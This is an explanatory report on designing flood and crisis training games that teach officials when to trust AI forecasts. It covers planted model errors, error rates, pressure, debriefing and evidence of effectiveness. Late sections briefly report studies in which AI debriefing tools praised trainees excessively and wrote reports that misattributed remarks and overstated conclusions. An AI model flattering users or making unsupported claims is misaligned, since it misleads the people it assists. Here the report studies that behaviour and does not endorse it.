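Exposure to errors can also backfire. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system that highlighted the words behind its answer. Some first practised finding the system's mistakes on eight reviews. They decided whether the advice was right, corrected the highlighted words and then saw the answers. The researchers expected this practice to make people more selective about when to follow the advice, but they simply relied on the AI less.

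Two features of the hotel-review task may explain why its result differs from the spacecraft results. The spacecraft students had practised for hours and could open readings that proved a diagnosis wrong. It is much harder to prove that a hotel review is fake, and in Berger and colleagues' data, people working alone did hardly better than chance. People who can't tell which advice is wrong can respond to errors only by trusting all of it less. The practice advice was also wrong in four cases out of eight, so the AI looked no better than chance.

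Experience may not help if people never find out the right answers. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Their ratings did not match the system's actual performance any better as they saw more cases. But only the researchers knew which assessments were correct, so participants had little to learn from. The experiment is evidence against relying on experience without feedback, and an exercise can easily provide feedback.

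Ventura and colleagues also compared five introductions to the system. Only one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the system's performance. It showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the assessment a great deal. A specific weakness like this gives people something to look for, whereas a general warning that "the AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every case. The study measured trust and estimates of accuracy, but not whether anyone followed the advice.

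### Errors with a clue

The designer has to choose errors that players could catch. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, describe a scheme by Skraaning and Jamieson that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, to help people design training scenarios. That is a sensible basis for a game too, because players see only the symptoms. In a game about a town behind a levee, the errors might look like this:

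| Error | What happens in the game | Clue that players could find |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The model forecasts a low peak because an upstream gauge is stuck | The gauge has shown 3.1 m for six hours, while the gauges on either side of it have risen |
| Situation outside the model's range | Debris blocks the bridge, and the model assumes that water flows freely under it | The model's fact sheet lists this assumption, and a traffic camera shows the debris |
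| Stale forecast | The map labelled "latest" uses data from 06:00, and it is now 15:00 | The time of issue is in the corner, and the rain radar shows a newer storm |
| Missed event | Water is seeping through the levee, and no alert appears | A resident reports a wet cellar, and an inspector's log mentions soft ground |
| Confident but false text | A language model's summary gives the north bridge as open | The police report it summarises gives the bridge as closed since 13:40 |

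Players should have enough time to find each clue. A designer can test this by giving the same screens to a colleague who knows the subject but not the planted error. If the colleague can't find the error without a deadline, players are unlikely to find it under time pressure.

Even experts miss many visible errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos after researchers had planted mistakes in them. The experts caught 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also rejected 10% of the correct scores. A beginners' session should therefore probably start with large errors, such as a forecast of 3 metres when the river already stands at 4, and leave subtle ones for later.

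If players learn after the exercise that the model was wrong and that nothing on the screen showed it, they can conclude only that they should have trusted it less. Real models do fail without warning, but the skill that helps then is keeping resources in reserve, such as a few buses in case the forecast is wrong. Organisers can train this skill by including an undetectable error and judging teams only on whether they had a fallback.

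Designers should also include advice that looks wrong but is right. For example, the model might recommend evacuating a dry district because the only road out will flood first, and players could confirm this on a map of road heights. If every surprising recommendation in the game is an error, players can score perfectly by rejecting anything that surprises them. They would then reject correct advice from a real model when it relies on information they don't have.

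### How often the model should fail

Realistic error rates don't suit short exercises. If a model is wrong with probability e and its errors are independent, the chance that a player meets no error in n decisions is:

**P(no error) = (1 − e)ⁿ**

If the model has a 5% error rate and each player makes 20 decisions, about 36% of players (0.95²⁰) would finish the exercise without seeing an error, and they would have learned to stop checking the model's output.

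| Error rate | Players who meet no error in 20 decisions | Decisions needed for 95% of players to meet one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

Raising the error rate to 20% solves this problem, but players may then expect the model they use at work to be wrong just as often. Suppose an officer is wrong 20% of the time on her own and has no time to check the model. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, she should follow it. If she has learned from a game with a 30% error rate to trust her own judgement over the model's, she will make 20 mistakes in every 100 decisions instead of 5.

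The organisers could instead give each player exactly one error in 20 decisions, at an unpredictable point. Everyone then meets an error, and the rate is still 5%. But players who know or guess the rule can stop checking once they have found it, and a single error is too few to measure anyone's skill. For more errors than that, there are three ways to limit the damage:

- **Tell players.** The briefing can give the real model's error rate and explain that the game's rate is higher. This costs nothing, and organisers should do it in any case. But the spacecraft experiments suggest that people learn more from what happens to them than from what someone tells them, so the game's rate may be what they remember.
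- **Vary the rate.** The model might make no errors in one session, one in the next and five in the third. Players can't then learn a fixed rate, and have to judge the model on the evidence in front of them. This takes several sessions, and the session without errors may teach some of them to stop checking.
- **Concentrate the errors.** The organisers can include more of the situations in which the real model is weak, and leave its error rate within each kind of situation unchanged.

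The last option does the least harm to what players learn. Suppose 6% of a flood model's real forecasts involve a blocked bridge. Half of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the others, so the overall error rate is (0.06 × 50%) + (0.94 × 2%), or about 5%. If 6 of the game's 20 forecasts involve a blocked bridge and 14 do not, the chance that a player sees no errors is now 0.5⁶ × 0.98¹⁴, or about 1%. Players see far more errors than they would at work, but they correctly learn that the model is unreliable when a bridge is blocked and reliable otherwise.

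This works only if the agency knows where its model is weak and players notice the pattern, which they may not do by themselves. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people relied on an AI tool to a similar extent whether it made errors on easy tasks or hard ones, although there was some sign that the pattern affected how well they expected it to perform. The researchers propose a follow-up experiment in which some participants are told about the pattern. In a game, organisers could describe the weakness in the briefing and then see whether players act on it.

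### Order, recovery and general distrust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. This could be a reason to start with a model error, so that players begin checking at once, or with successes, so that they don't dismiss the model.

The spacecraft experiment seems to favour an early error, while the hotel reviews seem to favour a late one. He and colleagues suspect that people relied on the AI less because they had seen its weaknesses early. But the students in the spacecraft experiment saw the "early" error only after a short practice run in which all the aid's diagnoses were correct, and they saw at least five more correct diagnoses after it. A reasonable order for a game is therefore a few correct forecasts that players can verify, one obvious error, a long run of mostly correct forecasts,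 and then a less obvious error of a different kind.

The long run matters because trust recovers slowly. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply after the early error and was still low after five correct diagnoses. They estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one false one. If an exercise ends soon after an error, players will therefore leave when their trust is lowest.

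Students kept opening nearly all the readings even as their trust in the model recovered. Trainers should want this result, because players are using a good model well when they trust it and still check the readings.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and concludes that people's stated trust can fall after an error without an equal change in how much they rely on the system. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately had an AI make errors, so the conclusion rests largely on a single experiment. Still, organisers shouldn't assume that players who complain about the model after an error have stopped following its advice.

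The greater risk in training is that players stop listening to the AI altogether. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI* (2026) describes a game in which players sort the victims of a mass-casualty event by urgency while a robot gives subtle hints. One group believed that a person was operating the robot, another that it was an autonomous AI collaborator, and a third that it was an AI competitor. Players who believed a person was operating it learned the most, while those with the AI collaborator were more inclined to blame the robot for failures. Hansol Rheem, the psychologist who led the research, thinks that people expect near-perfect performance from an AI and may ignore its advice once it disappoints them. As far as the university's account shows, his experiment didn't vary how well the robot performed, so this remains an interpretation. If he is right, telling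 players at the start how often the model fails would make them less disappointed when it does.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes a way to correct distrust and over-trust while a person is using a system. When the person's trust is low, the system gives reasons in favour of its answer, and when trust is high, it gives reasons why the answer might be wrong. An instructor could do the same between rounds. If a team has just rejected two good forecasts, the instructor could show it the evidence that supported them. If a team has followed every forecast, the instructor could explain why the next one might be wrong before the team decides.

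Whatever the order, organisers should measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance before and after the planted error, to see whether players have learned to check the model or only to distrust it.

### Deadlines, overload, conflicting reports and noise

Checking an AI's output is harder under pressure. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier reviews in which time pressure, mental overload and hard-to-verify output increased automation bias. Romeo and Conti conclude from their own review of 35 studies that people are less complacent about an AI's mistakes when they put more effort into checking.

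Even a little extra work can discourage people from checking an AI's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In the spacecraft, operators checked simple diagnoses almost completely, but they skipped steps when a complicated fault required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. This was most common among those whose aid also carried out the repair.

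| Pressure | Likely effect on checking | How to add it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Players skip checks, or look only at the quickest source | Leave time for some checks but not all |
| Overload | Players stop looking for hazards that have raised no alert, or miss the model's advice entirely | Send routine calls and requests that need an answer |
| Conflicting reports | Players look further, or believe whichever source agrees with them | Make one source newer or closer to the event, so that the conflict has an answer |
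| Noise | Players open a reading without taking it in | Play radio traffic, or let telephones ring, while they check |

The evidence is strongest for deadlines and overload. Overload doesn't always lead to over-reliance, since the doctors using TraumaFlow ignored many of its recommendations. There is less evidence on conflicting reports, because Fike and colleagues found that researchers had rarely varied them in experiments. The row on noise is a guess, based on the operators who looked at a reading without noticing it.

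A good deadline forces players to choose what to check. Suppose a team has 60 minutes to handle 12 recommendations from the model and 36 minutes of other work. That leaves 24 minutes, enough to check four recommendations at six minutes each. Three of the recommendations rest on old data, and a fourth would close the only road to the hospital. A team that checks those four has used its time well, even if it follows the other eight unchecked. A team that checks the first four to arrive may miss every error.

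If the deadline leaves no time to check a forecast, players can't practise checking. The exercise can still show a team that it needs to decide in advance what to do when it can't verify a forecast, but organisers shouldn't score players as over-reliant for following the forecast.

Players should learn to check for errors without pressure before instructors add it. Reichenbach and colleagues had their students diagnose faults by hand for about four hours on the first day, and admitted them to the experiment only if they passed a 45-minute test on the second. Without such a step, an instructor can't tell whether a player missed a stuck gauge because of the deadline or because she had never learned to compare gauges. It also helps to add one pressure at a time. If a team catches an error in a quiet round but misses a similar one when the telephones start ringing, the interruptions are probably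 the reason.

### Keeping players safe

Some stress is useful in training, because people will have to make these decisions under stress at work. *A Serious Game for Training Civil Participation in Flood Crisis Management* (Goodarzi, Maruscsák and colleagues, 2026) proposes a virtual-reality game in which residents cut the power, put up a barrier and find a safe way out as their home floods. The proposal draws on stress exposure training, in which people practise a task under controlled stress. The paper cites earlier work in which people trained this way felt less stress and performed more competently. The game is still a proposal, so there are no results from players.

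The game's safeguards apply just as well to an exercise in an operations room. Players get a clear warning about the stress beforehand and can withdraw. The action comes in segments of three to five minutes, with time to reflect, and the game gives more help in early attempts than in later ones. Players who fail get an explanation and no penalty. Because virtual reality makes some people feel sick, the game also limits movement and offers alternative controls.

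Officials may not feel able to use their right to withdraw if their superiors are in the room. Organisers can make it easier by agreeing on a signal that pauses play, letting anyone step out without giving a reason, and keeping individual results out of staff appraisals. They should also ask beforehand whether a scenario resembles something players have recently lived through. A team that lost colleagues in a flood last year can practise the same decisions in a wildfire scenario.

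Goodarzi and colleagues plan to measure stress by questionnaire, behaviour and physiological readings, and expect it to be lower in a test after the training than in one before. Lower stress could mean only that players had got used to the game. In training with a model, it could also mean that they had stopped checking and simply trusted the forecast. Organisers should therefore compare players' stress with how often they checked. A player who is calmer in the second session and still checks the river gauge has probably learned to work under pressure.

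## Debriefing the players

A team that has lost a simulated town to a flood will probably change something in the next round, but it may change the wrong thing. The flood came after a dozen decisions, and the team can't tell from the outcome alone which of them mattered, or whether it made a mistake at all. Players can work this out in a debriefing, before they take the wrong lesson back to work.

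### Correcting the wrong move

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people respond to failure when they have two AI advisers. Thirty people played a naval game, and the analysis covers 26 of them. Each player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes to defend one carrier and attack another. Once a minute, a defensive adviser and an offensive adviser each recommended how many aircraft to send, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. The screen showed a running score throughout, and a box at the end gave the final score, with negative scores shown as zero. After two practice games, everyone played six more at three levels of difficulty.

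Parakh and Feigh gave each game a label for the player's strategy:

| Label | How the player used the aircraft |
|---|---|
| S-0 | Mostly attack |
| S-1 | Balanced, sending defenders late and a few at a time |
| S-2 | Balanced, sending defenders late but together, or early but a few at a time |
| S-3 | Balanced, sending defenders together as soon as the enemy arrived |
| S-4 | Mostly defence |
| S-5 | Erratic, sending defenders when no enemy was near |

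Parakh and Feigh also recorded whether balanced players attacked early or late. The offensive adviser recommended attacking early, but they say the timing mattered less. S-1 tended to score best, while the defensive adviser's recommendations amounted to S-3, so a player who lost with S-3 should have started to overrule that adviser.

After scores of −4 or worse, players moved further towards defence than they did after scores of +4 or better (p = 0.043). Milder results showed no clear difference (p = 0.135). More defence was the wrong direction for anyone already playing S-2 or S-3. Other players kept the same defence after a bad game but delayed their attack. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser, since these players overruled the offensive adviser when the defensive adviser had given the more harmful advice.

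That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Parakh and Feigh rely mainly on regressions meant to show how often players switched strategy after good and bad games. The 26 players played six games each, which gives 130 pairs of consecutive games. The published estimates and standard errors imply that the first regression counted at least 119 of these pairs as switches. But players kept the same strategy in at least 27 pairs, so there can't have been more than 103 switches. The regressions seem to have counted the games that players began with each strategy, whether or not they then switched.

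If the figures on attack timing have the same problem, players had attacked late in 17 of 25 good games and only 6 of 22 bad ones. Delaying the attack may then have been a sensible correction, although differences in difficulty could also explain the pattern. Difficulty complicates the other results too. For 16 of the 26 players, an easy game always came just before a hard one, so they may have been responding to the new enemy rather than to their last score.

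The players were also all gamers under 40. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from the players' moves. After each game they asked players whether either adviser had given bad advice, but they didn't analyse the answers. An organiser can do better by asking players which decision they blame and then rerunning the game with only that decision changed.

### A sound decision with a bad result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person could have known at the time. For example, the town that can spend $0.6 million on evacuating to avoid a $3 million loss has a threshold of 20%, meaning that evacuating is worth the money only if the chance of flooding is higher than that. A well-calibrated model gives a 10% chance, the team decides to stay, and the town floods.

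Staying was still the right decision because it costs $0.3 million on average, half as much as evacuating. If the team decides to evacuate at every 10% forecast from now on, it will spend $60 million over the next 100 to avoid about $30 million of losses. Experienced people also make the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. Ramos and colleagues did so when they scored decisions in their flood game by whether the town flooded.

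The team can still learn from the flood how much loss evacuating would have avoided. If that was $8 million, the threshold should have been 7.5%, and a 10% chance of flooding was enough to justify evacuating. It is reasonable to revise the damage estimate, but one flood is hardly any evidence that the 10% was wrong.

Outcome bias also affects how much players rely on a model. A player who blames a calibrated forecast for the flood may reject the next forecast. A player who followed a forecast based on nine-hour-old data and got lucky with the weather has no reason to start checking when forecasts were issued. Organisers should discuss lucky decisions as carefully as unlucky ones, even though players who have just won may see no need.

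### The debriefing, step by step

QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, describes a common order for debriefings. The group sets ground rules, compares what it expected with what happened, discusses what went well and what it could improve, and sums up. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US government's healthcare quality agency, adds that nobody should blame individuals. After training in the use of a model, players also have to establish what the model produced and learn where the organisers tampered with it.

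Suppose the model's 10% forecast used a reading from a stuck river gauge, and a correct reading would have raised the forecast to 45%. The debriefing could go as follows.

1. **Players describe what happened.** In Pyrotown, the wildfire role-play, the mayor of each group first gives a summary of two or three minutes, and Flores and Stoof then ask questions such as which decision had the most impact and why. It helps if players write down their answer to that question before anyone speaks, or the most senior person's explanation may become everyone's.

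2. **The group reconstructs each important decision from the log.** At 14:00 the model gave a 10% chance, the team had 20 minutes left to decide, and nobody had opened the gauge page. The page showed one gauge at 3.1 metres for six hours while its neighbours rose. The group lists what players knew and what they could have found out in time, and leaves out everything that happened later.

3. **The organisers reveal the planted errors.** Some players will have spotted the stuck gauge during the previous step. The organisers shouldn't point it out any earlier, because the fault will then seem obvious and players will find it hard to say honestly what they could have noticed. They should also reveal which surprising forecasts were right.

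4. **Players judge the decision before discussing the result.** Staying was reasonable if the chance was 10%, but the team had time to check the gauge and didn't. That would have been a mistake even if the town had stayed dry.

5. **The group agrees on a rule for next time.** "Be more careful with the model" is too vague to follow. "If a gauge hasn't changed for three hours while its neighbours have, phone the operator before using the forecast" tells people when to act and what to do. The group can test the rule on the rest of the log. If it would have caught the stuck gauge and held up only one good forecast out of 19, it is probably worth keeping.

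A long exercise contains too many decisions to review them all this way, so organisers should pick two or three. At least one should be a decision where players followed good advice or rejected bad advice, so that they know which habits to keep.

### Replaying one decision 100 times

Calling a decision sound but unlucky can sound like an excuse. A computer model can show players the other ways the storm could have gone. It returns to the moment of the decision, draws 100 possible outcomes that fit the information available then, and works out the losses each choice would have led to.

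For the stuck gauge, the organisers could run this twice:

| Information used | Floods in 100 replays, on average | Cost of staying each time | Cost of evacuating each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's forecast (10%) | 10 | $30 million | $60 million |
| The forecast with the gauge corrected (45%) | 45 | $135 million | $60 million |

The first row shows players that staying made sense if the forecast was sound. The second row shows them what they missed by not checking the gauge. The flood they experienced in the game is only one of the outcomes in each row.

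Players need to see more than a handful of replays, because a small sample can mislead them. With a 10% chance of flooding, ten replays have about a 7% chance of producing three or more floods, which would make staying look more expensive than evacuating. With 100 replays, the chance of such a misleading result is below 0.1%. Players also see all the outcomes at once, so the latest one can't dominate their judgment, as recent results seemed to do in Meyer's experiments on hurricane protection. This gives some reason to expect that replays help, but doesn't prove it.

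The method suits some games better than others. The Hurricane Decision Simulator already generates its storms at random, so its developers could restart a storm from the same point as often as they liked. A game with a precomputed library of storms needs enough that begin alike and end differently. In a paper game, organisers can shuffle 100 cards, ten of them marked "flood", and let players turn them over.

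Replays can also test the explanations that players wrote down at the start. If a team thinks it lost people because it closed the bridge too late, the program can close the bridge an hour earlier and change nothing else. Both versions should use the same 100 storms, so that luck can't account for the difference. In the naval game, one set of replays could delay the attack and another could delay the defenders, and players would see which change raised the score.

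But the replays have the same faults as the game. If the game's traffic moves too fast, for example, leaving late will look safe in nearly all 100 replays, which is more persuasive than a single lucky escape. Organisers should therefore repeat the replays with at least one assumption changed.

### Evidence that debriefing improves performance

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined the results of 46 samples. On average, debriefing improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations compared with control conditions, or by 0.54 when three unusually large results are excluded. The average debriefing lasted only about 18 minutes.

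The reported 25% improvement from debriefing matches a change in rank and doesn't mean that scores rise by a quarter. With d = 0.67, the average person who has had a debriefing does better than about 75% of those who haven't, compared with 50% if debriefing had no effect.

The benefit was similar after simulated tasks (0.70) and real ones (0.56), and the small difference disappeared without the three outliers. It was much larger when someone rated performance subjectively (1.07) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.58), so the lower figure is the safer estimate. Many of the studies also didn't assign people at random. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared people or teams with themselves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. However, the effect was slightly larger in the samples with a separate control group, so practice is unlikely to explain all of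 it.

Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, found a larger average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Their average combines several kinds of outcome, which QIC-WD lists as attitudes, knowledge, processes such as communication, and task performance. People who enjoyed a debriefing and felt more confident afterwards would raise the average even if they did the task no better, so the larger figure doesn't necessarily mean that debriefing works better than the earlier estimate suggested.

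The tasks in this research include reviving newborns in a simulator, soldiers' navigation missions, factory production, business decisions and conversations with patients about suicidal thoughts. Most of the studies are from the military and healthcare, and fewer are from emergency management.

Neither meta-analysis includes reliance on a model as an outcome. People who learn from discussing a resuscitation can probably also learn from discussing a forecast, but the effect could be smaller or even negative. For instance, if a debriefing covers only the model's failures, players may leave more inclined to reject its good advice. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found better results when the debriefing focused on the same level, individual or team, that the researchers then measured. An organiser who wants each officer to check forecasts should therefore discuss individual checks, not just how well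 the team communicated.

### Who should lead it

The two meta-analyses seem to give different results on facilitators. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 for debriefings with a facilitator and 0.25 for those without, but the second figure comes from only two samples. In Keiser and Arthur's larger meta-analysis, team debriefings worked best when the team led itself, and self-led debriefings worked best with an objective record such as a video. According to QIC-WD, individual debriefings worked better with an expert leader. A team with a good log may therefore not need a facilitator for most of the discussion.

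Facilitators often talk too much. *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education* (Alnazawi and Almarhabi, 2026) describes a study in which 15 novice instructors spoke for an average of 56% of the debriefing. Those who talked more tended to rate their own debriefings lower. An instructor who knows where the planted errors are may find it especially hard to keep quiet. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis counted a session as a debriefing only if participants took an active part in working out the lessons, so a lecture on what players missed would not qualify.

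When players lead their own debriefing, they may not know enough to correct a mistaken explanation. A team that wrongly thinks it attacked too early could spend 20 minutes agreeing on how to attack later. Evangelou, Mulders and Träg (2026), in *Debriefing in Virtual Reality Simulations for the Development of Counseling Competences*, cite research in which novices debriefing on their own reflected only superficially, but also studies in which self-led groups given prompts did as well as facilitated ones. For training with a model, organisers could give the team the log, a list of questions and a sealed sheet describing the planted errors, to open after the second step.

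AI can write a report for the people in the debriefing or lead the conversation itself. Tscholl, Ebensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in simulation debriefings*, tried the first approach in anaesthesia training in Zurich. Two systems using the same language model produced 26 reports on teamwork from transcripts of nine simulated emergencies, and four experts reviewed them. The experts liked the quotations, some of which captured moments they had missed. But the reports sometimes attributed remarks to the wrong person, including remarks the instructors made over a loudspeaker, and drew conclusions that the quotations didn't support. One expert noted that "the wording is very assertive and explicit." The trainees never saw the reports, so the study doesn't show whether the reports would help them learn.

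A transcript also leaves out anything people did without speaking. An officer who opened the gauge page, saw a normal reading and silently followed the forecast would seem to have checked nothing. An AI-written report on reliance needs to draw on the game's log as well as the transcript.

AI could also check players' conduct against a list. *LogiDebrief* (2025) does this for emergency calls, using formal rules together with a language model. It reports that language models given only the checklist had F1 scores below 40%. (F1 runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a system misses items or reports false ones.) The models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Still, if the game already records whether a player opened a page, a simple rule can report it without a language model.

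After a counselling exercise in virtual reality, Evangelou and colleagues gave 45 students a debriefing led by either a person or a chatbot. The students' ratings of their own counselling skills rose after the debriefing, with no significant difference between the groups, but they liked the human-led version better (4.4 against 3.9 out of 5). This doesn't show that the chatbot was as good, because the groups were small, the students rated themselves, and nobody went without a debriefing for comparison. On the other hand, the chatbot used a small language model that was already weak by the standards of early 2025.

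Chatbots may also be too positive. Träg, Mulders and Evangelou (2026), in *Too Positive to Be True?*, classified 958 statements from AI-guided and human-led debriefings in the same kind of training. The AI was significantly more positive and made far fewer negative statements, though this didn't predict how students rated their own skills. In a flood exercise, a chatbot that congratulates a team on a lucky result would reinforce outcome bias. Stocks, Place and colleagues (2026), in *AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing*, also warn about excessive praise and note that chatbots have trouble reading gestures, emotions and team relationships.

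The evidence on AI in debriefing is still limited. Alnazawi and Almarhabi found only seven studies in healthcare simulation that met their criteria, and these mostly examined whether the tools worked and whether people liked them. Stocks and colleagues found the best support for automated tutors that measure physical skills, such as how a trainee moves surgical instruments. Those tutors work from clear measurements, and an exercise with a risk model can provide these too if it records the time of each forecast, check and decision. An AI could draft a timeline from these records, linking every entry to the log, and leave the players to decide what they should have done.

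## Testing whether the training works

An agency that has paid for a game will want to know whether its officers now use models better. Organisers often answer with evidence for a weaker claim, such as that players enjoyed the day. Four claims need separate evidence:

| Claim | Usual evidence | Other explanations for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Players liked the training | Ratings straight after play | The day was fun, or players were being polite |
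| They scored better in the game | Scores over successive rounds | They learned how this game behaves |
| They did better on a new task | A different problem and model, some weeks later | The more capable people got the training |
| They did better at work | Records of real decisions | The storms were easier, or the model improved |

After the second CHAMP exercise, 77% of players felt prepared, but this measures confidence, which belongs in the same category as liking the training. The students who saw false diagnoses in the simulated spacecraft checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards, but on the same system they had trained on. The West Point cadets had a low over-reliance rate on an unfamiliar task, but they weren't randomly assigned to military education, so their result doesn't show a training effect.

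Evidence of how trainees perform on the job is the hardest to get because disasters are rare. An agency could look at routine decisions instead. A river forecaster may consult a flood model several times a week, and the agency can use the log to see whether she checked the forecast's time of issue before passing it on. Checking a routine forecast is much easier than deciding whether to evacuate a city, but it is real work, and it provides hundreds of decisions a year to study.

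### What simulation games teach in general

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) combined 65 samples totaling 6,476 trainees. It compared people who had learned from a simulation game with people who hadn't.

| Outcome | Reported advantage of the game | Approximate effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability | 20% | 0.52 |
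| Knowledge of how to do something | 14% | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of facts | 11% | 0.28 |
| Retention | 9% | 0.23 |

The last column is correct only if the percentages are changes in rank, like the 25% reported for debriefing. If they are, the average person trained with a game knew more facts than 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the game had made no difference.

Confidence rose about twice as much as factual knowledge or retention. This could be a problem when training people to use a model, because an officer who has become more confident without becoming much better may reject more of its good advice. None of these figures measures reliance on the model, and even fewer studies examine transfer. *Digital simulation‐based training* (2014), a meta-analysis of confidence and transfer, combined only 15 studies from 25 years of research.

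A game's advantage also depends on what the comparison group did, and it is easy to beat no training at all. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues on two reasoning biases, a game on its own worked no better than a slideshow lecture, and only people who got both kept the full benefit four weeks later. This fits Sitzmann's conclusion, quoted in Games and Learning, that simulation games work best as part of a wider course, when trainees learn actively and can replay the game as often as they like.

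### What reviewers find about crisis games

*Gaming a Crisis* (Nieuwborg and Wolbers, 2026) maps 472 papers on serious games, tabletop exercises and wargames about crises and disasters. It groups the papers by theme and describes how researchers have judged the games. It doesn't calculate an average effect, so it doesn't show how well such games work.

The quality of the methods varied widely. Papers on healthcare often mentioned a tabletop exercise without explaining what happened in it, so readers can't tell whether the players had real choices or followed a script, and another hospital couldn't repeat the exercise. Nieuwborg and Wolbers call for validated measures instead of improvised questionnaires after play, and for studies that follow people over time and compare their training with their performance in real incidents.

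Scores within a game may be a poor measure of whether training works. Gordon and Yiannakoulias had people play a game in which they decided how to protect a home against flooding, and found that floods in the game influenced these decisions more than players' real experience of floods did. Players' scores in training may likewise improve because of what happened in earlier rounds, and the improvement could disappear when they return to work.

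### The bias-reduction games

The best evidence for transfer comes from games unrelated to storms. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid several teams to build games to make analysts less prone to common errors of judgement. One of these errors is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

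*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two of the games. In the first, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out three biases. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, the player sees how biased her decisions were, and she practises on new problems. The second game works in much the same way but covers three other biases.

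The researchers randomly assigned people to play a game for about an hour or watch a half-hour training video on the same biases. Participants answered questionnaires before training, immediately after it, and online 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. Across both experiments, 481 people completed the laboratory session and 388 completed the follow-up.

| Fall in overall bias score | Game, straight after | Game, at follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, at follow-up |
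|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

The first game had a clear advantage over its video at both points. The second had a smaller advantage, which was no longer statistically significant after 12 weeks (p = 0.057). The games took twice as long as the videos, so part of the difference could come from the extra time spent on the subject.

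The first game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the questionnaires tested those and three others. Players improved on both sets, which suggests they learned something more general than the answers to the practice problems.

The videos were better at teaching people to recognise and name the biases, at least straight after training. In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on this and those who played the game scored 59, but the players' own judgements were less biased. Knowledge of a bias and the bias itself can also change differently over time. *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame* reports three experiments with another IARPA game, each with over 600 students. Players' tendency to see themselves as less biased than other people kept falling over the following eight weeks, while their knowledge of that bias rose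 at first and then faded. A quiz on the definition of automation bias would therefore be a poor test of whether an officer checks forecasts.

### A test that students didn't know about

Questionnaires remind people that someone is testing them for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Graduate business students at HEC Paris signed up to play *Missing* in sessions offered over a 20-day period. In one of their ordinary courses, they also had to solve a business case that wasn't on the syllabus. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody mentioned a connection. Some students happened to get the case before playing the game and others after.

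The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to enter a race on a cold day, at the risk of an expensive engine failure. The story and the possible winnings make racing seem the better choice. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and on its own it seems inconclusive. The student has to compare that chart with a second one, which shows races without failures, to see that the engine is almost certain to fail.

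Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% made the inferior choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students (p = 0.022). Sellier and colleagues describe the trained students as 29% less likely to make that choice, but their percentages give a drop of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. That is a useful gain from a game lasting 80 to 100 minutes, although most trained students still chose to race.

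The gap between game and case averaged 18 days, but it was 11 days or less for 125 of the trained students and 43 to 52 days for the other 57. The share who raced was 56.8% in the first group and 63.2% in the second. That difference could easily be chance, so the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded. But the difference between 63.2% and the untrained students' 72.2% could also be chance (p is about 0.24), so the evidence that the effect lasts six weeks is weak.

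### Criticism and replies

The students weren't randomly assigned, so those who signed up for early sessions may have been more diligent, and the trained group did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues reply that the effect remained when they adjusted for that test, grades and other differences. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, where 50% of the trained students raced compared with 86% of the untrained. This is a good answer when the gap between training and the case is short, but it doesn't cover long gaps. Students with a gap of 43 days or more took the case after all the game sessions had ended, so nearly all the untrained students they were compared with must have come from other classes.

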